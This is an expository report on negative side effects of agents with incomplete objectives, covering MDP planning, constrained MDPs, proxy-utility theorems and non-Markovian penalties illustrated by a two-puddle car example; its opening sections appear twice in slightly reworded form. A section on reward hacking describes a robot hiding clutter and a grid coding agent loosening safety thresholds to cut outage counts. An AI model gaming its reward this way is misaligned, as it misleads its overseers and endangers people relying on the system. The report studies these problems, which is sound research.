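# Negative side effects of agents with incomplete objectives: the Markovian and non-Markovian cases

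## What an agent's objective leaves out

In research on artificial agents, a negative side effect is an undesired effect that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones, and that the agent's model or objective does not represent. A robot that carries a box across a room and breaks a vase on the way has caused a negative side effect. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues devoted a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to the problem, and most of the technical results on it date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers call a side effect Markovian when it depends only on a single action in a single state, and non-Markovian when it depends on more of what the agent did. Both terms come from the Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choice that nearly all of this work uses.

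### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a simple example. A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, and a rug lies across the direct route. The designers included everything in the robot's model that affects how long the pushing takes, but they didn't consider what the box would do to the rug. The robot takes the direct route and dirties the rug.

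A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the researchers' tests, a state records the robot's two coordinates on a 15-by-15 grid, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of surface is under it. The actions are the robot's moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after each action in each state. The reward scores each action in each state. Here it is easier to use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Each action takes one unit of time, which is its cost.

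The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. If something in the robot's history affects what happens next, the designer has to include it in the state.

A policy is a rule that tells the robot which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. When the robot follows a policy from start to finish it leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it went through. Its primary task is whatever the reward or cost function states, in this case getting the box to the goal in the least expected time. A planner solves the task by working out V(s), the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s, from the equation

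V(s) = min over a of [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

where C is the cost of the action, T the transition probability and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The best policy picks the minimising action everywhere.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves, four of them across the rug, and the route around the rug takes 12. The planner chooses the direct route because it is shorter, and would do so even if the other route took only 11 moves. The robot can tell rug from floor because its state includes the surface type, but its cost function doesn't take surface type into account.

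A designer who does know about the rug could add a penalty for dirtying it to the cost of each move, but would then have to decide how many seconds a dirty patch is worth. A constrained MDP avoids that decision by keeping a second cost, D(s,a), separate from the first. It asks for the policy that minimises the expected total of C while keeping the expected total of D at or below a limit d. Eitan Altman wrote a book on the model in 1999, and work on side effects such as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) cites it. If D counts rug cells crossed and d is zero, the robot goes round the rug. If d is 4, it goes straight across. If d is 2, and there are only these two routes, the best policy picks each with equal probability, averaging two cells and 11 moves. The limit therefore applies to the average over many runs, and on any one run the robot may still cross all four cells.

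All of this supposes that somebody thought of the rug.

### Why the model is incomplete

The 2022 article attributes the gap partly to two old difficulties in artificial intelligence. The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an action to have its usual effect. Pushing moves the box only if the floor is dry, the box isn't stuck, the wheels grip, and so on. The ramification problem is that no one can list everything else that follows from an action. Pushing the box may dirty a rug, and it also makes noise, wears the floor and drags along whatever was underneath.

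More effort at design time would help with some of this, but not all. The overview article *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) adds that people use agents in settings where designers did not test them, and that users differ in what bothers them. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that had not come up until the product reached a part of the world where people sleep on floors.

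Designers sometimes leave out an effect they know about because a full model is too slow to plan with. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot on a sidewalk that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. The robot can plan faster with a reduced model that leaves out sliding, but when it does slide, it has no plan for being in the street and has to stop there to compute a new one.

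The person who writes the goal may also not be the person who built the model. When one engineer wrote both by hand, the goal and the model usually matched. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) raises the concern that when a program learns the model from data, the goal writer may not know which features it contains or may misread what they refer to. The model may have no term for the thing that gets damaged, in which case nobody can write a goal that protects it directly. An untrained user may also assume that the machine will fill in the obvious, as another person would.

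People do fill in the obvious for each other, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) starts its argument from this fact. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that contracts cannot cover every case. Human contracts still work fairly well because the people who carry them out also count it against an action if their community regards it as wrong. The paper concludes that researchers should treat a misspecified reward as a fundamental condition, "not merely the result of poor engineering". The sources of incompleteness above support this conclusion, since a better engineer would have remembered the rug but left out something else.

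### What optimisation does to the things left out

An incomplete objective would do little harm if the agent's effects on whatever the objective omits were small or tended to cancel out, but there are two reasons to expect more harm than that.

One is indifference. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an objective that covers one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". If the objective gives those other aspects no weight, even the smallest gain on the task determines what the agent does, as with the 11-move detour. The paper also argues that the resulting disturbances will be bad on average, because the existing state may already reflect what people want. A rug in someone's living room is probably clean because someone cleaned it, so a random change is more likely to make it worse.

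An agent that is merely indifferent to what its objective omits does harm only by coincidence, as when the rug happened to be in the way. There is much stronger reason to expect harm when the task and the omitted things draw on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In one model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U rises strictly with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with each attribute, limits how much of everything the world can hold at once. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function over only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can. The first result is that if this process settles, every unmentioned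 attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. The system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their own run of the example, utility first rises, because the starting point was heavy on diversity and well-being, then levels off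 and drops. The same happens whichever pair of attributes the designer picks.

A loss of 30% is bounded, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no bound. If they hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is that the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as that level is compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum that things can get very bad before it is reached.

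How much of this carries over to the box robot? Not a great deal, I'd have thought a careful reader would say, and rightly.

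## What an agent's objective leaves out

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an artificial agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones and that the agent's model or objective does not represent. A robot that carries a box across a room and breaks a vase on the way has completed its task but caused a negative side effect. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues devoted a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to the problem, and most of the technical results on it date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers call a side effect Markovian when it depends only on a single action and the state in which the agent takes it, and non-Markovian when it depends on more of what the agent did. Both terms come from the Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choice that nearly all of this work uses.

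### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, with a rug lying across the direct route. The designers included everything that affects how long the pushing takes in the robot's model, but they didn't consider that the box could dirty the rug. The robot therefore takes the direct route and dirties the rug.

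A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the tests, a state consists of the robot's two coordinates on a 15-by-15 grid, whether it is pushing the box, and the kind of surface under it. The actions are the robot's moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state from the current state and action. The reward is a score for each action in each state. It is easier here to use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Every action has a cost of one unit of time.

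The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. If something in the robot's history affects what comes next, the designer has to include it in the state.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action the robot takes, or with what probability, in each state. When the robot follows a policy from start to finish it leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it went through. Its primary task is whatever the reward or cost function states, in this case getting the box to the goal in the least expected time. A planner solves the task by working out V(s), the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s, from the equation

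V(s) = min over a of [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

where C is the cost of the action, T the transition probability, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The best policy picks the minimising action everywhere.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves, four of them across the rug, and the route around the rug takes 12. The planner sends the robot over the rug because that route takes fewer moves, and it would do the same if the route around took 11. The robot can distinguish rug from floor because its state includes the surface type, but the cost function doesn't take surface type into account.

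A designer who knows about the rug could add a penalty for dirtying it to the cost of each move, but would have to decide how many seconds a dirty patch is worth. A constrained MDP makes this conversion unnecessary. It keeps a second cost D(s,a) separate from C, and the planner looks for the policy that minimises the expected total of C while keeping the expected total of D at or below a limit d. Eitan Altman wrote a book on the model in 1999, and work on side effects such as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) cites it. If D counts rug cells crossed and d is zero, the robot goes round the rug. If d is 4, it goes straight across. If d is 2, and there are only these two routes, the best policy chooses each with equal probability, for an average of two cells and 11 moves. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so the robot may cross all four cells on any one run.

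### Why the model is incomplete

A limit on dirt helps only if someone foresaw that the rug could get dirty. The 2022 article attributes such omissions partly to two old problems in artificial intelligence. The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an action to have its usual effect. Pushing moves the box only if the floor is dry, the box isn't stuck, the wheels grip, and so on. The ramification problem is that no one can list everything else that follows from an action. Besides dirtying the rug, pushing the box makes noise, wears the floor and drags along whatever was underneath.

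More effort at design time would help with some of these omissions, but not all. In their overview article *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) add that people use agents in settings where designers didn't test them, and that users differ in which side effects they mind. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product had reached Asia.

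Sometimes designers know about an effect but leave it out of the model because planning with the full model is too slow. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. A reduced model that leaves out sliding lets the robot plan faster, but if the robot slides, it has no plan for its new state and has to compute one while standing in the street.

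The person who writes the goal may also not be the person who built the model. When the same people wrote both by hand, the goal usually matched the model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, worry about models learned from data, where the goal writer may not know which features the model contains or may misunderstand what they refer to. If the model has no term for the thing at risk, nobody can write a goal that protects it directly. An untrained user may also assume that the machine will infer obvious requirements the goal doesn't state, as another person would.

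People do fill in the obvious for each other, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield build on this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that contracts cannot cover every case, but the people who carry them out also weigh the consequences of doing things that their community regards as wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should treat a misspecified reward as fundamental and "not merely the result of poor engineering". The sources of incompleteness above support this conclusion, because a better engineer would have remembered the rug but would still have left something else out.

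### What optimisation does to the things left out

An agent's effects on whatever its objective leaves out are unlikely to be small or to cancel out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Even the smallest gain on the task then determines what the agent does, as with the 11-move detour. The paper also argues that the resulting disturbances will tend to be bad, because the current state of the world may already reflect what people want. A rug in someone's living room is probably clean because someone cleaned it, so a random change is more likely to make it worse.

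If an agent is merely indifferent to what its objective omits, it causes harm only by coincidence, as when a rug happens to be in its way. There is much stronger reason to expect harm when the task and the omitted things draw on the same limited resources, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this case.

In their model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U rises strictly with each of them. Each attribute has a floor, and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with each attribute, limits how much of them the world can hold at once. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function over only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can. If this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its floor. If one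 were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the slack this creates in the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their own run of the example, utility first rises, because the starting state was high in diversity and well-being, then levels off and drops. Utility eventually drops whichever pair of attributes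 the designer picks.

A loss of 30% is bounded, but their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low. The set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also have a low enough minimum that utility can fall very far before the attribute reaches it. Diminishing returns in every attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

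Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider how this loss might be avoided. If the robot held every unmentioned attribute fixed, a gain on a well-chosen proxy would be a gain in utility. But nobody has listed those attributes, so it is hard to tell the robot to hold them fixed. If the person can instead replace the proxy at regular intervals, loss is no longer certain, but with a worst-case robot the safest choice is still to switch it off at once. To show a better outcome, they have to assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's corrections.

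Only part of this applies to the box robot. The theorem describes an agent that optimises indefinitely in a world where everything competes with everything else. The robot saves only a few seconds by dirtying the rug, and it stops once the box arrives.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the gap through information. They work out how much a designer would have to convey to a very capable agent before its objective was safe. "Consequentialist" here means that the reward depends only on the outcome, whatever actions led to it. Performance counts as catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The lower baseline is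 roughly what results when a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. Write q for a value just above the lower baseline, and p for the best average chance that such an agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. The information the objective needs is then at least

(1/p) × KL(V†, q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far apart two probabilities are. In words, the designer has to pick out a safe outcome, and then do it again for every fallback the agent might need because the first choice turned out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks.

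That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is only about 2.3 bits, and even with p at one in a billion the bound is less than 300 megabytes, too little to be an obstacle. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The proof also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The paper relaxes the second assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argues that the bound stays large.

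The 2026 paper mainly adds a claim about capability. In its model, a random or simple policy is safe, and the danger comes from competence. An agent that stays close to an uninformed policy can do better than that policy even when its objective carries very little information. On this account, the box robot does limited damage because its capabilities are limited.

### What counts as a negative side effect

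The 2022 article defines negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects" that occur in addition to the intended ones. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability of the side effect when the agent follows trajectory ζ in environment E. The function includes the environment because the same moves that cause harm elsewhere do none over bare floor. The penalty is a separate function because how heavily a side effect should count depends on the user's tolerance.

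Klassen and colleagues use a wider definition, in which a side effect is any change in the real world that the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The change need not be bad. If the robot happens to clear a doorway by moving the box, that is a side effect on their definition but not on the narrower one. The definitions also differ on effects that the designer knows about. Once the model includes a penalty for dirt, a dirty rug is modelled and so falls outside the narrower definition, but it is still a side effect on the wider one because the goal did not prescribe it.

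A program can apply the wider definition without knowing what anyone wants, by counting the features that changed, but this definition includes many effects that nobody minds. The narrower one covers only unwanted effects but raises the question of whose wishes count. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2021) argues that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's owner may not mind, and neither may the user of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians. In the rest of this discussion, "undesired" means undesired by the user or by whoever sets the agent's limits, though this can leave out others the agent harms.

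The overview article sorts side effects by seven properties, four of which affect what a planner can do. Severity ranges from mild to safety-critical. If a car misses a construction worker's hand signals, the side effect is safety-critical, and the usual response is to take the car off the road and redesign it. Most methods for MDPs address side effects of moderate severity, which matter but do not justify withdrawing the product. A side effect is reversible if the agent or someone else can undo it, as when a person repaints a scratched wall. Breaking a vase is irreversible.

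A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. Whether such a policy exists depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent. For example, an agent that has to cross a room without dirtying the floor covering can go around a rug in the middle, but not a wall-to-wall carpet. When the side effect is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much of it to accept in order to complete the task.

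Observability is the easiest property to misread, because an agent's sensors may detect a scratch on the wall even though nothing in its model marks scratches as undesirable. If a person judges which effects are harmful, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that lead to them. An agent that has to recognise harms without help needs far more general knowledge.

### Reward hacking, accidents and attacks

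Reward hacking is the problem most similar to negative side effects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes it as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as intended. Its household example is a robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to ask the user whether the job got done. The user would say no in the cabinet example but yes in the rug example, where the box is in the right place and the complaint is about something else.

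Reward hacking and negative side effects can occur together. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid that is rewarded for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This hacks the reward by lowering the count, and it also raises the risk of a blackout, which the reward doesn't account for.

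The overview excludes system failures and deliberate attacks. If a motor burns out and the robot drops the box, the plan was not at fault, and if somebody tampers with the robot's sensors, the attacker is responsible for the harm. Side effects can still happen by chance. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that occasionally slips and scratches the wall while pushing a box as an example of a probabilistic side effect. The distinction between side effects and system failures is not always clear. The vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook hair for dust, which looks at least as much like a failure of perception as an omission from its objective.

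A side effect does not show that the agent had the wrong goal. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. Any passenger would endorse that rule, but the cars' programming left out the fact that edging forward startles the birds into leaving. The developers later added it. In other cases, no added knowledge would prevent the side effect. If every road to the destination has puddles, for example, the car will splash through some of them, and the user may decide to accept the car as it is.

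## Harm from one action and harm from a whole course of action

A user may tolerate a car that occasionally splashes someone but object to one that does it all the time, an example from *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023). The car's model includes everything it needs to reach its destination quickly, but not how often it has driven fast through a puddle. Whether the next splash is one too many depends on the route so far, which the car's current state doesn't record.

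### Two definitions

In the 2022 article, Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect Markovian if it is "observed immediately after an action execution in a state". In that case, the trajectory in their probability function N(ζ, E) is a single state-action pair, ζ = {(s₁, a₁)}. They also define the penalty as a function of a whole trajectory, but their method for learning from feedback uses a penalty for each state-action pair and assumes that an action in a given state either always causes the side effect or never does.

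Srivastava and colleagues sort complete trajectories into non-overlapping categories, λ₁ to λ_K. One category is for trajectories with no side effect, and the others might be "mild" and "severe". A trajectory's category is generally that of the worst thing that happened along the way. A side effect is Markovian if it depends on a single state-action pair, and non-Markovian if the category may depend on the entire trajectory. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) sort trajectories in the same way in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*.

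The rules behind the categories can differ in whether steps must be consecutive to count. In one of Low and colleagues' tests, a robot may spend one time step in a dirty zone without causing a side effect. Two or three steps cause a mild side effect and four or more cause a severe one, whether or not they are consecutive. In another test, a heating system has to keep a server room below 21°C, and only consecutive steps above that temperature count. Four hot steps in a row cause a severe side effect, but four hot steps separated by cool ones cause none.

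In Srivastava and colleagues' test of their car, driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby is a mild side effect if it makes up more than 25% of the route. A car that has driven fast through puddles on 3 of 10 grid cells is at 30%, but if it adds three dry cells to its route, it drops to 23% and out of the mild category, even though it has thrown up just as much water. Nobody can tell which category the trip belongs to until it ends. By contrast, one fast pass through a puddle next to a pedestrian is enough to put a trip in the severe category.

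### Timing, dependence and additivity

These definitions combine three separate tests: whether people can observe the effect at once, whether it depends on a single action in a single state, and whether the penalty for a trajectory is the sum of penalties for its state-action pairs. The dirt on the box robot's rug passes all three if each dirty patch matters equally. It appears immediately, it comes from pushing the box over that patch, and each such move can have its own penalty.

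Suppose that the robot bumps a pipe while turning and starts a slow leak, and a stain appears on the wall the next day. The effect depends only on one action in one state, so it is Markovian by Srivastava and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't fit the 2022 wording because nobody observed it immediately. If the planner's model includes the leak, the planner can add the whole repair bill to the cost of that turn. But because of the delay, a person supervising the robot sees nothing wrong at the moment when they would have to object.

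The reverse can happen with splashes. Suppose a user tolerates two splashes but not three. The third offends immediately, so it passes the timing test, but it offends only because of the first two. The wording of the 2022 definition and its notation give different results here, since a trajectory with a single state-action pair contains no earlier splashes and N would be zero for it. Separate penalties cannot represent the user's view either, because the user tolerates any single splash, so the penalty for each must be zero and the total for three is also zero.

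The splash itself is Markovian because the car's speed and the puddle determine whether water hits the pavement, whatever happened earlier. Only the user's objection depends on the history. The separate penalty function in the 2022 article allows for this.

Any trajectory's penalty can be made additive by assigning each step the amount by which it raises the total. For the three splashes, those amounts would be zero, zero and the full penalty. They add up correctly, but the last one can't be worked out from the current state and action alone. *TraCeS* (2025) learns per-step penalties of this kind from labels on whole trajectories. Each is a function of the state, the action and a running summary of what came before, which the policy also receives. Calling a penalty additive is therefore informative only if each term depends on just the current state and action. Saisubramanian and colleagues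 state the condition in this form when they explain that their learning method can't handle a penalty that doesn't split up this way.

Harm that builds up over a whole trajectory can still be additive. If every rug cell costs the same to clean and the robot never crosses a cell twice, the total cleaning cost is the sum of the costs for the cells it crosses. But Srivastava and colleagues call the damage mild up to 25% of the rug and severe beyond that, and adding up a separate penalty for each cell can't produce a jump at that threshold.

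Below, "Markovian" describes only what a side effect depends on, given the states in the agent's model. The third splash could therefore count as Markovian for a car whose state includes a splash counter.

### Two puddles

The following example is invented for this report. A car passes two puddles. At each one it can drive slowly, which is harmless, or fast, which saves a minute but splashes someone with probability 1/2, independently of the other puddle. The user tolerates one splash per trip but not two. The car can see whether it has just splashed someone, but its state at the second puddle is the same either way.

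A driver with a memory can drive fast past the first puddle, then slow down for the second only if someone got wet at the first. This saves one minute for certain and another with probability 1/2, for an average of 1.5 minutes, and never splashes people twice.

A driver without a memory must fix a probability p of going fast at the first puddle and q at the second. The average saving is p + q minutes, and the probability of two splashes is (p/2)(q/2) = pq/4. That probability is zero only if p or q is zero, which limits the average saving to one minute. The least risky way to save 1.5 minutes on average is to go fast at one puddle and, with probability 1/2, at the other, which gives a 12.5% chance of two splashes.

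| Policy | Minutes saved (average) | Splashes (average) | Chance of two splashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast at the first, slow at the second | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast at the first, coin toss at the second | 1.5 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| Fast at the first, fast at the second only if nobody got wet | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fast at both | 2 | 1 | 25% |

The driver has to remember whether the car made a splash at the first puddle. Remembering only the car's speed doesn't help, because a fast pass may or may not have made a splash, and the only way to rule out a second one is to go slowly.

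Suppose the designer tries to get the best policy by adding a penalty of c minutes per splash. Driving fast at a puddle then saves one minute and adds an average penalty of c/2 minutes. If c is below 2, the car drives fast at both puddles, saving two minutes with a 25% risk of two splashes. If c is above 2, it drives slowly at both and saves nothing. If c is exactly 2, every policy scores the same.

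Separate penalties for the two puddles do somewhat better. If the penalty is below 2 at the first puddle and above 2 at the second, the car drives fast and then slowly, which saves one minute without risk. The designer can't get the car to save 1.5 minutes by adjusting them, because the penalty at the second puddle is the same whether or not anyone got wet at the first. If the second penalty is exactly 2, the car is indifferent between driving fast and slowly there, so driving fast every time scores as well as the policy with memory.

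A penalty of P minutes for splashing at both puddles, with no penalty for a single splash, does work. After a splash at the first puddle, driving fast at the second saves one minute but adds an expected penalty of P/2 minutes, so the car slows down for any P above 2. After a dry pass, the car can't complete a pair of splashes, so it goes fast. Going fast at the first puddle therefore saves an average of 1.5 minutes over both puddles, while going slowly there saves only one. But to apply this penalty, the planner needs a record at the second puddle of what happened at the first, which the controllers of Srivastava and colleagues are meant to provide.

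The same difficulty arises in tasks that have nothing to do with side effects. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function, which has no access to the history. Their tasks include sets of acceptable behaviours and rankings of trajectories. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward function or detect that none exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of their counterexamples, in which there are two states and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each. A user who wants the car to drive fast at exactly one puddle, and doesn't mind which, has this kind of preference.

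*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why such cases fail. A reward function determines a list of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those lists. If "fast only at the first puddle" and "fast only at the second" are both optimal, then both speeds are on the list at both puddles, so "fast at both" and "slow at both" are optimal too.

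### Why the best policy may need a memory

Researchers also use "Markovian" to describe policies. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a Markovian policy chooses its action from the current state alone, while a non-Markovian one can use the whole history of states and actions. Planners usually search only among Markovian policies, and for ordinary cost functions the best of these does as well as any non-Markovian policy.

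*Structure Theorems for Real-Time Variable-Rate Coding With and Without Side Information* (2011) gives the standard argument for a task with a fixed number of steps, where the aim is to minimise the expected sum of costs. At the last step, the lowest possible cost is the minimum of ρ(s,a) over actions a, which depends only on the current state s. One step earlier, the planner adds the cost of the current action to the expected value of that minimum, and this total again depends on the history only through the current state. Repeating this back to the first step gives a best action for every state at every step, whatever happened before.

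This argument works only if the final cost depends on the final state and action alone. In the puddle example, the cost of driving fast at the second puddle also depends on whether there was a splash at the first, so the planner needs the history even at the last step, where the argument begins.

An expected sum of costs depends only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, and a policy without memory can reproduce those frequencies. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies when Markovian policies are enough in this sense in continuous time. The driver with a memory goes fast at the first puddle on every trip and at the second on half of them. The driver who tosses a coin has the same frequencies, so the two rows of the table agree on minutes and average splashes. They differ in the chance of two splashes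 because the coin toss does not depend on what happened at the first puddle.

The agent may not need to remember much. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies how to maximise the probability that the total cost of a run satisfies some condition, such as staying within a budget. Once the state includes the cost so far, a policy that depends only on this enlarged state is enough, but the number of states grows with the size of the budget. For the two puddles, the agent needs only a single yes-or-no entry.

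### The expected number of splashes and the chance of too many

Since the user tolerates one splash, a designer might use a constrained MDP that limits the expected number of splashes to one. The car would then drive fast through both puddles. This averages one splash per trip, which meets the limit, but on a quarter of trips the car splashes people twice.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. Every fast pass saves one minute and adds half a splash on average, so a limit of d splashes lets the driver save 2d minutes, however the splashes are spread over trips. With a limit of 0.75, the driver with a memory and the one with the coin are equally good solutions. A planner that considers only memoryless policies would return a policy with at least a 12.5% chance of two splashes.

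For some tasks, a limit on the average total cost is the wrong constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. The car could meet that limit on average by arriving with plenty of charge on most trips and running flat on the others. The alternative is to keep the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold η below some small number ε.

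*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several ways to state such limits. The strictest limit on a total requires the total to stay below the threshold with probability 1. If the limit is one splash, the driver with a memory meets this requirement, but the driver with the coin does not. Wachi and colleagues show that an agent can meet it by checking each step against its remaining budget. The car would start with a budget of one splash and, after using it, would have to avoid any action that might cause another.

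A low enough limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states also guarantees a limit on the probability of entering one, because by Boole's inequality that probability is no higher than the expected number. But a limit set this way can be far too strict. The probability of two splashes, for example, is at most half the expected number of splashes. To guarantee a chance of no more than 12.5% from this bound, the designer would have to set the limit at 0.25 expected splashes, which saves only half a minute. A planner with a memory that limited the probability directly could save 1.75 minutes at the same risk, by also driving fast at the second puddle on half of the trips with a splash at the first. If the user accepts no risk of a second splash, a limit based on this bound rules out driving fast altogether. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically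 Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

Replacing a limit on probability with an average can also make a requirement too weak. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from the requirement that the agent stay safe throughout a run with high probability, and replaces it with a requirement on the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the steps. Every policy that meets the original requirement meets the new one, but some policies that meet the new one fail the original. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of 100 steps. If the steps are independent, only about 37% of runs are free of unsafe states. If the unsafe steps all fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs are free of them. The average probability of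 being safe at a step is 99% in both cases. The paper compensates by tightening the new requirement enough that any policy that meets it also meets the original one, up to a chosen number of steps.

A probability is itself an average of zeros and ones, so averaging alone does not cause the difference. Low and colleagues limit such an average. They give a trajectory a one if it belongs to a given category of side effect and a zero otherwise, so they can require, for example, that 95% of trajectories be free of side effects. This is the right quantity to limit for the two puddles. But the policy in their formulation depends only on the current state, so at zero risk it could still save no more than one minute.

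Srivastava and colleagues describe their limit as applying to the "expected frequency" of each category. A trajectory receives its non-Markovian category only once, at the end, so this is a limit on a probability, except that a discount factor gives later events less weight. With the factor of 0.99 used in their tests, a side effect at the end of a 30-step trip counts as about three quarters of a side effect, so a nominal limit of 10% would allow a true probability of about 13%. The discount makes no difference in their main tests because the limit there is zero.

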